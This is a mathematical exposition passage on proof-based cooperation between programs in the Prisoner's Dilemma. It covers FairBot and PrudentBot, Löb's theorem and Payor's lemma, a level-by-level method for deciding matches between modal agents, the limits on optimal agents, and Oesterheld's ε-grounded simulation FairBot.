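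PrudentBot cooperates with itself. We have just shown that PA+1 proves PB(DB) = D, so PA proves that PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot test. Therefore ⊢ PB(PB) = C ↔ □(PB(PB) = C). This is Henkin's equation, so PB(PB) = C follows by Löb's theorem.

The table gives the score of the agent in each row against the agent in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
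|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These calculations follow the proofs one pair at a time. Kripke models give the same results by a mechanical calculation.

### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger theory

Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both of its searches. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. We have seen that no such proof exists, because this defection depends on a failed search. The modified PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot. It would also defect against itself, because its own defection against DefectBot also depends on a failed search.

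*Intuitive cooperation* explains this with a story about a tournament. A player asks Shady, an honest adviser, whether an opponent would cooperate with a rock that holds down the "defect" button. The answer depends on what Shady would tell the opponent, and Shady can't vouch for his own honesty, so the player needs a friend of Shady's who can vouch for him. Shady corresponds to PA and the friend to PA+1.

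PrudentBot's DefectBot test must use a stronger theory than its search for the opponent's cooperation, and this difference can stop two versions of PrudentBot from cooperating. Suppose one version raises both theories by one step, searching for cooperation in PA+1 and running the DefectBot test in PA+2. It defects against DefectBot because its search in PA+1 fails. Proving that failure requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. The original PrudentBot runs its test in PA+1, so the raised version fails that test and the two defect against each other. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes this fragility.

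As a partial remedy, Barasz and colleagues suggest running the DefectBot test in PA+n for a much larger n. The agent can then cooperate with more opponents, including the raised version. The agent remains unexploitable because it still requires a PA proof that its opponent cooperates.

### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) proves cooperation in a different way, using a lemma by James Payor.

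**Payor's lemma.** If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that they will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. Lines 1 to 4 prove that such a group is trustworthy, so it cooperates.

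Löb's theorem starts from the simpler assumption ⊢ □x → x, but its proof uses D3 (□p → □□p) and an extra self-referential sentence ψ, constructed by the diagonal lemma. The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither, although we still need the diagonal lemma, or some similar method, to write an agent that refers to itself.

A reply to Critch's post proves the lemma with Kripke models. Suppose the assumption is true at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so □x is true and x is false at some world v accessible from u. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world accessible from v where x is false, which contradicts □x being true at v.

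This argument works in every Kripke model, but Löb's theorem fails in a model with a single world that has access to itself and where x is false. □x is also false there, so □x → x is true even though x is false. Payor's lemma still holds in this model because its assumption is false.

For PA itself, the two results apply to exactly the same sentences. Lines 1 to 4 derive Löb's assumption from Payor's. Conversely, the internal form of Löb's theorem is □(□x → x) → □x, so ⊢ □x → x implies Payor's assumption. Therefore, whenever Payor's lemma establishes cooperation between agents in PA, Löb's theorem does too.

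### Agents built for Payor's lemma

Critch applies the lemma to groups. Suppose three agents cooperate when the sentences A, B and C, respectively, are true, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. Each agent may use its own extension of PA, and □E means that all three extensions prove E. Each agent cooperates if its extension proves □E → E, the claim that if all three extensions prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does.

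If all three theories prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate. In symbols, this is ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. This box also satisfies D1 and D2, so Payor's lemma gives ⊢ E.

Critch estimates that this argument is about a third as long as one that uses Löb's theorem, at 6 lines instead of 18, counting the proof of the theorem itself. A mathematician can cite the theorem instead of proving it, which makes the argument for FairBot even shorter, but the difference in length could matter to an agent that has to find the whole proof within a fixed length.

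Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, describes agents for two players. The simplest pair satisfies

A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □A.

The second agent is a FairBot. The first cooperates if it can prove that a proof of its own cooperation would make the other agent cooperate. Their cooperation needs only D1:

1. ⊢ □A → B, by the definition of B.
2. ⊢ □(□A → B), from line 1 by D1.
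3. ⊢ A, from line 2 and the definition of A.
4. ⊢ □A, from line 3 by D1.
5. ⊢ B, from lines 1 and 4.

Payor's agent is also unexploitable. Let B now mean that an arbitrary opponent cooperates, and suppose the agent cooperates. Then PA proves □A → B. By D1, PA also proves □(□A → B), and therefore A, then □A, then B. If PA is sound, the opponent cooperates.

With D3 we can carry out this argument inside PA, as another reply to Critch's post does, and obtain ⊢ A → □B. The converse holds because □B implies □(□A → B) and hence A. So ⊢ A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's equation. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes this equivalence and finds that Slepnev's original definition is equivalent too. Payor's rule therefore describes the same behaviour as FairBot's, but the proof that the agents cooperate is different.

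Payor had hoped to get away from Löb's theorem because he wanted agents that see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. He later acknowledged that his constructions were closer to the theorem than he had thought. In one reply, he assumes ⊢ □A → A and proves Löb's theorem using a sentence X that satisfies X ↔ □(X → A). If ψ is the sentence from Löb's own proof, with A in place of φ, then □ψ satisfies the same condition, so X is equivalent to □ψ by the uniqueness of fixed points. Payor added in a further note that his constructions did seem better founded than ones that rely on Löb's theorem, though he could not yet explain why.

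One objection in the replies to Critch is that □A → B is true whenever □A is false, so an agent that proved its own cooperation unprovable would also prove □A → B and cooperate with anyone. This cannot happen in PA, which never proves that a sentence is unprovable. But PA can sometimes prove that a sentence has no proof of up to k symbols, so a version with a limited proof search needs a separate argument.

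Payor's lemma may have a wider use if we replace proof with high probability. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Someone may think their beliefs about x are very likely to be accurate while giving x a low probability, so trust in a belief no longer implies the belief. The post presents Payor's lemma as a better candidate, but it does not derive a decision procedure for the probabilistic case.

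## How does a finite computation settle what two modal agents do?

So far, each match between proof-searching agents has needed its own argument, and most of those arguments depended on seeing where to apply Löb's theorem. For a large class of agents, including FairBot and PrudentBot, a mechanical method can determine the outcome instead. It turns the two agents' definitions into a small table of truth values, and the last column gives their actions.

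### Modal agents and their rank

We now shorten X(Y) = C to X(Y), so that ¬X(Y) means that X defects against Y. The definitions of FairBot and PrudentBot become

FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB)

PB(Z) ↔ □Z(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DB))

for every opponent Z. On the right are modal formulas about what Z does, either against the agent itself or, in PrudentBot's second condition, against DefectBot. Both formulas are fully modalized, because every action of Z appears inside a box. Barasz and colleagues turn this pattern into a definition.

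**Definition.** An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k and a fully modalized formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) such that, for every agent Z,

⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

An agent that refers to no other agents has rank 0.

| Agent | Formula | Refers to | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | no other agent | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | no other agent | 0 |
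| FairBot | □p | no other agent | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |

The agents Y₁, …, Yₙ must have lower rank so that definitions cannot be circular. Barasz and colleagues compare this to Russell's theory of types, which sorts objects into layers and lets a definition refer only to lower layers. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses "rank" differently, to mean the maximum depth of nested boxes. By that definition, FairBot has rank 1 and PrudentBot has rank 2.

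The definition allows searches only for proofs about the opponent's actions. Letting an agent also search for proofs about its own action against Z, or about what the simpler agents Yᵢ do against Z, would not produce any new agents. Each Yᵢ(Z) is equivalent to a formula about Z's actions, which we can substitute for it. X(Z) then appears on both sides of its equation, but on the right it is always inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem gives an equivalent formula without it.

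### One equation for each match

When both players are modal agents, X's formula contains Y(X) and Y's formula contains X(Y). Putting one into the other gives a single equation. For PrudentBot against FairBot it is

PB(FB) ↔ □□PB(FB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)).

We first solve the simpler match that FB(DB) belongs to. DefectBot's formula is ⊥, so FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. The last part of the equation becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is provable, so the equation reduces to p ↔ □□p. Its only solution is ⊤, so PrudentBot cooperates.

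**Theorem.** If X and Y are modal agents, there is a closed formula ψ such that ⊢ X(Y) ↔ ψ. This ψ is the fixed point, unique up to provable equivalence, of the equation we get by substituting Y's formula into X's.

The proof is by induction on the sum of the two ranks. Let X₁, X₂, … be the simpler agents that X refers to, and Y₁, Y₂, … those that Y refers to. By definition, PA proves that X(Y) is equivalent to X's formula applied to Y(X), Y(X₁), Y(X₂) and so on, and that Y(X) is equivalent to Y's formula applied to X(Y), X(Y₁), X(Y₂) and so on. The matches of Y with the Xᵢ and of X with the Yᵢ have a smaller sum of ranks, so we already have closed formulas for their outcomes. PA proves each outcome equivalent to its closed formula, so by the substitution lemma we can replace the outcome with the formula, even inside boxes.

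The result is an equation in which X(Y) is the only unknown and appears on the right side only inside boxes. The formula ψ satisfies the same equation. By the uniqueness of fixed points in arithmetic, PA proves X(Y) ↔ ψ.

The theorem needs both agents to be modal. If only X is, its equation still holds, but nothing determines the value of Y(X).

### Evaluating the equations by level

We evaluate the equations one world at a time, as we did for the Gödel sentence, because this is quicker than writing out ψ and working out whether it is true. The worlds, which we call levels, form the chain 0, 1, 2, …, and each has access to all lower ones. Every box is true at level 0.

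1. Write down the equations for X(Y) and Y(X), and for all the simpler matches they depend on.
2. At level 0, take every box as true and work out the actions.
3. At each later level, take □A as true if □A and A were both true one level down, and as false otherwise. Then work out the actions.
4. Stop when no box has changed since the level before. A final value of true means C, and false means D.

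Step 3 is never circular, because each action on the right of an equation is inside a box, and the value of a box depends only on lower levels. Once a box becomes false, it stays false, because the level where the formula inside it was false is below every later level.

For FairBot against itself, the only equation is FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB).

| | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| □FB(FB) | true | true |
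| FB(FB) | true | true |

No box has changed, so we can stop, and FairBot cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both looked consistent in this match. The outcome is cooperation because the box is true at level 0. FairBot therefore cooperates there, which keeps the box true at level 1 and every later level.

Against DefectBot, the equations are DB(FB) ↔ ⊥ and FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB).

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
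|---|---|---|---|
| DB(FB) | false | false | false |
| □DB(FB) | true | false | false |
| FB(DB) | true | false | false |

The final value is false, so FairBot defects.

Another example is FairBot against its mirror image, the agent that defects if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. At level 0, FairBot cooperates and the mirror image defects. From level 1 on, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved the same outcome in 2026 for the versions with limited searches.

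### When the values stop changing

Suppose the equations contain m different boxed subformulas. Then no value changes after level m.

This holds because the boxes determine everything else. At any level, once we know which boxes are true, the equations give us the actions, and the truth tables give us the truth values of all remaining formulas. So if no box changes its truth value between level n and level n + 1, no formula changes either.

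In that case nothing changes at level n + 2 either. If □A is true at level n + 1, then A is true at level n. Since A has the same value at level n + 1, □A is still true at level n + 2. Boxes that were false stay false. The same argument applies to every later level, which also justifies stopping at step 4.

All m boxes are true at level 0, and a box that turns false stays false. Until the values settle, at least one box must turn false at each new level, so there can be at most m such levels.

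The rule concerns boxes, so stopping as soon as an action has the same value twice can give the wrong result, for example in PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot.

### PrudentBot's matches

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's equation is

PB(CB) ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤).

The table leaves out □⊤, which is always true.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
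| ¬□⊥ → ¬⊤ | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤) | true | true | false | false |
| PB(CB) | true | true | false | false |

PrudentBot defects, but stopping at level 1 would suggest that it cooperates. The formula inside the box for the DefectBot test first fails at level 1, which makes the box itself false only at level 2.

Against FairBot, there are two actions to follow, together with FairBot's action against DefectBot.

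| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| FB(DB) | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) | true | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)) | true | true | true |
| □FB(PB) | true | true | true |
| PB(FB) | true | true | true |
| □PB(FB) | true | true | true |
| FB(PB) | true | true | true |

The conditional ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) is true at level 0, even though FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there, because ¬□⊥ is false at that level.

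When PrudentBot plays itself, the test concerns its own action against DefectBot. That action is equivalent to □⊥, as FairBot's is.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| PB(DB) | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬PB(DB) | true | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬PB(DB)) | true | true | true |
| □PB(PB) | true | true | true |
| PB(PB) | true | true | true |

These results agree with the ones we proved pair by pair.

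### Why the final value is the agent's action

We still have to connect the levels with arithmetic. Assume that PA is sound, and let A be any closed formula. We will prove two claims:

- PA proves A if and only if A is true at every level.
- A is true if and only if its final value is true.

The notation □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front, so □⁰⊥ is ⊥ and □²⊥ is □□⊥. This formula is true at the levels below n and false at level n and above.

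Suppose A is true at every level. Take any world in a finite transitive tree in which no world has access to itself, and let its height be the number of steps in the longest path that starts there. A world of height h has access only to worlds of height below h, and to at least one of each such height. By induction on h, each closed formula has the same value at a world of height h as at level h. So A is true at every world of every such tree. GL is complete for these trees, so GL proves A, and therefore PA does too.

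Suppose A is false at some level n. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is false only at level n, so A → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥) is true at every level. By the previous paragraph, PA proves this implication. If PA also proved A, it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which has the form □φ → φ with □ⁿ⊥ as φ. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □ⁿ⊥. But □ⁿ⊥ is false if PA is sound, so PA does not prove A, which completes the proof of the first claim.

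The second claim follows from the first. The final value of □C is true exactly when C is true at every level, which is exactly when PA proves C. That is what □C means, so the final value of every box is its actual truth value. A closed formula consists of boxes, ⊤ and ⊥ joined by connectives, so its final value is correct too.

The first claim also implies that two closed formulas with the same value at every level are provably equivalent, so we can identify a sentence from its row in a table. For example, PB(CB) and □□⊥ are both true at levels 0 and 1 only, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent.

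### What PA+n can settle

At level 0, □⊥ is true, so level 0 corresponds to a situation in which PA is inconsistent. At level 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent and PA+1 is not. In general, PA+n is the first inconsistent theory in the series at level n. If PA is sound, every PA+n is consistent, so none of these situations is the actual one. But PA cannot rule any of them out, so it proves only what holds at every level.

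PA+n can rule out some of them. Its strongest consistency axiom is ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is false below level n and true from level n on. PA+n proves A exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A, and by the first claim this happens exactly when A is true at level n and every higher level.

Each table therefore shows which theory is strong enough to predict the result. FairBot's defection against DefectBot begins at level 1, so PA+1 proves it but PA does not. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot begins at level 2, so proving it requires PA+2. Two FairBots cooperate at every level, so PA is enough to prove that they cooperate.

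If a match between two modal agents has m boxed subformulas, PA+m always settles what the two agents do. Barasz and colleagues point out that some non-modal agents' actions are undecidable in every PA+n. One example is an agent that cooperates if and only if the theory combining all the PA+n is consistent.

### PrudentBot with a weaker test

We saw that PrudentBot stops cooperating with itself if it runs the DefectBot test in PA instead of PA+1. Let W be this weakened agent. Its definition leaves out the assumption ¬□⊥:

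W(Z) ↔ □Z(W) ∧ □¬Z(DB).

Against DefectBot, W cooperates only at level 0, as PrudentBot does. When W plays itself, the table is as follows.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W(DB) | true | false | false |
| ¬W(DB) | false | true | true |
| □¬W(DB) | true | false | false |
| □W(W) | true | true | false |
| W(W) | true | false | false |

¬W(DB) is false only at level 0, which makes □¬W(DB) false from level 1 on. W then defects against itself at level 1, and □W(W) becomes false at level 2. Nothing further changes at level 3.

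W does much worse than this one match suggests, because it defects against every modal agent. Suppose W cooperated with a modal agent X. Both boxes in W's definition would then be true at every level, so at level 0 X would cooperate with W and defect against DefectBot. But X's formula is fully modalized, and at level 0 all its boxes are true whoever the opponent is. X must therefore make the same move against W and DefectBot at level 0, so W's two conditions can't both hold. PrudentBot avoids the contradiction because its DefectBot test starts at level 1, where a modal agent can make different moves against different opponents.

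The same calculation explains why PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with its raised version, R, which searches for cooperation in PA+1 and runs the DefectBot test in PA+2. PrudentBot always passes R's test, so the table shows only PrudentBot's test, which R fails.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(DB) | true | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬R(DB)) | true | true | false | false | false |
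| PB(R) | true | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬□⊥ → PB(R)) | true | true | true | false | false |
| R(PB) | true | true | true | false | false |

R fails PrudentBot's test because the test includes level 1, where R still cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects from level 2 onward, and R defects from level 3 onward. If PrudentBot ran its test in PA+2, the test would start at level 2, R would pass, and the two would cooperate.

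### What the calculation costs

With m boxed subformulas, we need at most m + 2 columns, including the extra one that confirms nothing has changed. We fill in each column by going through the equations once. If the equations have s symbols, the calculation takes roughly m × s steps. Since m is at most s, the time is at most quadratic in the length of the equations.

Deciding whether GL proves a formula with variables is PSPACE-complete, and we may have to try many trees. For a closed formula, we only need to check a single chain of levels.

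The number of equations is also manageable. If X refers directly or indirectly to *a* other agents and Y to *b*, the match involves at most (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) pairs of agents, with two actions for each pair. PrudentBot against itself gives at most four pairs, some of which coincide.

Writing out the closed formula ψ can take far longer than filling in the table. With ten boxed parts, the general recipe for fixed points leads to 10! = 3,628,800 equations with one box each, while the table gives the same answer in at most twelve columns.

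It also takes far less computation than running the agents' proof searches. However, a table only establishes that PA has a proof of cooperation, and does not produce the proof or bound its length.

### The Haskell checker and ModalAgents

Two of the paper's authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote the Haskell program that the group used to check results it had proved by hand.

Researchers later extended the program to an agent that chooses by proving what each of its possible actions would lead to. For one decision problem, the output contradicted a result that they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof, found an error, and then proved what the program had calculated. They had written the extension quickly and did not guarantee that the code was correct, so the agreement between the program and the new proof was useful evidence for both.

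A proof assistant can provide a stronger guarantee. A. M. Berns's ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean 4 project, formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own Lean project. They note that it has no evaluator, which in their project determines what a program does when it runs against another, so ModalAgents doesn't replace the Haskell checker. Like GL, it also treats provability as unbounded and so doesn't represent proof length, which Duclaux and colleagues had to add for their agents' limited searches.

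## What can modal agents not do, and which agents fall outside the framework?

We can calculate the outcome of every match between modal agents because their definition is narrow. The definition excludes some agents, such as CliqueBot, and limits how well any modal agent can do.

### Modal agents respond only to behaviour

Barasz and colleagues call two agents Y and Y′ behaviourally equivalent if PA proves Y(Z) ↔ Y′(Z) for every agent Z. An agent X is behavioural if it treats equivalent opponents alike, meaning that PA proves X(Y) ↔ X(Y′) for every such pair.

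**Theorem.** Every modal agent is behavioural.

To prove this, let X be a modal agent with formula φ that refers to the simpler agents X₁, …, Xₙ. By definition, PA proves

X(Y) ↔ φ(Y(X), Y(X₁), …, Y(Xₙ)),

X(Y′) ↔ φ(Y′(X), Y′(X₁), …, Y′(Xₙ)).

If Y and Y′ are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves Y(X) ↔ Y′(X), and Y(Xᵢ) ↔ Y′(Xᵢ) for each Xᵢ. The substitution lemma lets us replace each input with its equivalent, even inside boxes. The right-hand sides of the definitions of X(Y) and X(Y′) are therefore provably equivalent, and so are X(Y) and X(Y′).

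CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is not behavioural. A second program could have an extra space in its text but still check whether its opponent's text is that of the original CliqueBot. Both programs would cooperate with the original and nobody else, so they are behaviourally equivalent. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the second program, so by the theorem it is not a modal agent. The second program must look for the original's text because, as *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) points out, two versions that each look for their own text behave differently.

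Modal agents treat CliqueBot exactly as they treat DefectBot. If X is modal, its text and the texts of the agents it refers to all differ from CliqueBot's. PA proves this, and therefore proves that CliqueBot defects against all of them. PA also proves that DefectBot defects against all of them, so X's formula φ has the same inputs in both cases.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

A rank-0 agent that did PrudentBot's job without the DefectBot test would be simpler, but there isn't one.

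**Theorem.** If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and ⊢ X(FB), then ⊢ X(CB).

Since X refers to no other agents, its formula has the single input Z(X).

1. ⊢ X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤), because CooperateBot always cooperates.
2. ⊢ □X(FB), from the assumption by D1.
3. ⊢ FB(X), from line 2 and the definition of FairBot.
4. ⊢ X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤), from line 3 by the substitution lemma.
5. ⊢ X(CB), from lines 1 and 4 and the assumption.

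The theorem covers every rank-0 agent X that mutually cooperates with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot and CooperateBot then both provably cooperate with X, and X has no other information about them. PrudentBot can distinguish them because they act differently against DefectBot.

The theorem also settles a proposal that comes up in Filan's interview with Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld finds PrudentBot's test somewhat artificial, because an agent really wants to know whether its own defection would make the opponent defect. The proposal is to search first for a proof that the opponent will cooperate even if the agent defects, and to defect if there is one. Otherwise, the agent cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. If we call this agent E, its definition is

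E(Z) ↔ ¬□(¬E(Z) → Z(E)) ∧ □(E(Z) → Z(E)).

E's definition refers to E's own action, but the fixed-point theorem lets us eliminate that reference, which leaves a modal agent of rank 0. E defects against CooperateBot, as intended. By the theorem on rank-0 agents, PA therefore cannot prove that E cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects. E is unexploitable, so it defects too.

E does better against itself. The first box contains ¬E(E) → E(E), which is equivalent to E(E), and the second contains a tautology. The equation is therefore p ↔ ¬□p, whose solution is ¬□⊥. If PA is consistent, E cooperates with itself, but PA cannot prove that it does. Oesterheld suspected that incompleteness would cause trouble for the proposal, and it does when the opponent is FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will.

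### Is there a best modal agent?

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, some program cooperates with everyone except X, and DefectBot scores 3 against that program while X scores at most 1. In the early 1990s, Luca Anderlini and David Canning published impossibility results of this kind for games between Turing machines.

That opponent recognizes X by its text, which no modal agent can do, so it does not rule out an agent that does best against all modal opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to such an agent.

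**TrollBot** cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

TrollBot(Z) ↔ □Z(DB).

FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they score 1. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot. An agent that cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent defects scores 3, because it provably cooperates with DefectBot but defects against TrollBot. It scores 0 against DefectBot.

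We can construct an opponent like TrollBot for any two modal agents X and Y that act differently against some modal agent V. Suppose X cooperates with V and Y defects. From some level n on, X(V) is true, so PA+n proves it. Let Z cooperate with an opponent if and only if PA+n proves that the opponent cooperates with V. Then Z cooperates with X. If PA is sound, PA+n does not prove that Y cooperates with V, so Z defects against Y. X therefore scores at least 2 against Z, and Y scores at most 1. If instead X defects against V and Y cooperates, let Z search for a proof that its opponent defects against V.

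Swapping X and Y gives another opponent, and Y outscores X against it. So for any two modal agents that behave differently, each does worse than the other against some modal opponent.

Filan compares this to an unfair test in decision theory, in which someone punches anybody who follows one theory and gives everyone else a million dollars. Oesterheld replies that the outcome of a fair test should depend on what people do, not on the theory they follow, but he doubts that this condition is enough. TrollBot supports his doubt because it meets the condition, responding only to behaviour.

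**JustBot** cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot:

JustBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FB).

FairBot has the same right-hand side as JustBot, so the two are behaviourally equivalent, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But JustBot's search concerns how the opponent treats FairBot, not how it treats JustBot, so a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text exploits JustBot. Results against modal opponents therefore cannot establish that an agent is safe against programs in general.

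**WaitFairBot** is a family of agents, one for each number n:

WFBₙ(Z) ↔ ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → Z(WFBₙ)).

The first part is false at levels 0 to n, so WFBₙ defects against everyone at those levels. From level n + 1 on, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated with it at every lower level from n upwards.

Suppose a modal agent X defects against DefectBot. From some level on, X(DB) is false. Choose n at or above that level.

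1. At levels 0 to n, WFBₙ makes the same moves as DefectBot, both against X and against the simpler agents that X refers to.
2. X's action at a level depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels. So at level n, X treats WFBₙ as it treats DefectBot, and defects.
3. That defection makes the box in WFBₙ's definition false at level n + 1 and at every later level.
4. WFBₙ therefore defects against X at every level.

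X could have earned WFBₙ's cooperation by cooperating for longer, as CooperateBot does. But whichever level X settles by, a larger n defeats it. For example, let F be a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(WFB₁) | true | true | true | true | true |
| WFB₁(F) | false | false | true | true | true |
| F(WFB₃) | true | true | true | false | false |
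| WFB₃(F) | false | false | false | false | false |

F cooperates up to level 2 whatever its opponent does. This is long enough for WFB₁ to start cooperating, but not for WFB₃.

Barasz and colleagues only outline a proof, and their outline includes the stronger claim that X defects against WFBₙ. This claim is true if X has rank 0 but can fail otherwise. For example, suppose X cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. Then X defects against DefectBot, but it cooperates with WFBₙ because WFBₙ cooperates with CooperateBot from level n + 1 on. WFBₙ defects against X. Their main claim, that X and WFBₙ never achieve mutual cooperation once n is large enough, still holds.

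A weaker standard of optimality is still possible. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet, since one is unlikely to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot by chance. They leave open whether anyone can make this standard precise.

### Agents that compare texts or quantify over agents

Programs that inspect their opponent's text are common in practice. Filan took part in a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, where players submitted short JavaScript programs with a time limit. Many cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string announcing cooperation. This check is quick, but it does not establish what the opponent will do. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words other programs searched for and defected anyway.

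An agent might also base its decision on its opponent's behaviour in general. Barasz and colleagues suggest an agent X that cooperates with Y if some formal system proves both that Y cooperates with X and that Y is unexploitable, meaning that every agent Z cooperates with Y if Y cooperates with Z. GL cannot express this second condition because it has no quantifiers, and adding them would make it undecidable. The condition is also hard to prove. FairBot's unexploitability depends on the soundness of PA, so X must be allowed to assume that another system is consistent. Barasz and colleagues think that agents of this kind might avoid some of the obstacles to optimality.

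Agents with a limited proof search also fall outside the definition. Critch and colleagues consider it unclear whether known results provide a bounded version of every modal agent.

### Simulation with a coin

The formulas of GL are true or false at each world, so they cannot directly describe an agent that tosses a coin. Yet a coin is enough to repair the simplest idea for a cooperative program, which is to simulate the opponent and copy its move. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the following program, known as the ε-grounded FairBot:

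1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and return the same action.

When two copies meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1 and contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01. Every program above the innermost one copies its cooperation, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

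Without the coin, the match's equation would be p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. The coin gives the chain of simulations a starting point, as level 0 does for a match between modal agents.

The program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so scores 1 − ε on average, where FairBot scores 1. We can calculate how large ε may be before defection pays. In our payoff table, a player gets 2 points if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Suppose an opponent defects with probability d. The ε-grounded FairBot copies the defection with probability (1 − ε)d, so the opponent's average score is

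2(1 − (1 − ε)d) + d = 2 + (2ε − 1)d.

If ε is at most 1/2, the opponent cannot get more than 2, and two such programs form a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit as 2/3 because in its payoff table cooperation is worth 3 points to the other player.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Similarly, we can turn any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for a game played once.

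### Simulation compared with proof

Cooper and colleagues think the main practical advantage of simulation is that it works against opponents that are hard to analyse. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, but running the network is easy.

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain of simulations, and Filan objects that the two programs then spend a long time simulating each other for nothing. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and work out the result without running the whole chain. Critch and colleagues disagree with his view that simulation is more efficient than proof, arguing that a proof search can be faster if it first tries hypotheses that would cut short the agents' reasoning about each other.

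A player need not know which method the other has chosen, because the two kinds of program cooperate. Let G be the ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld's proof for G against FairBot runs:

1. ⊢ □G(FB) → FB(G), by the definition of FairBot.
2. ⊢ FB(G) → G(FB), because G either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. ⊢ □G(FB) → G(FB), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ G(FB), from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so G does too. So that PA can express the coin flip, Oesterheld gives G an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, G cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. Line 2 then needs only two cases, one for strings that start with three zeros and one for all others.

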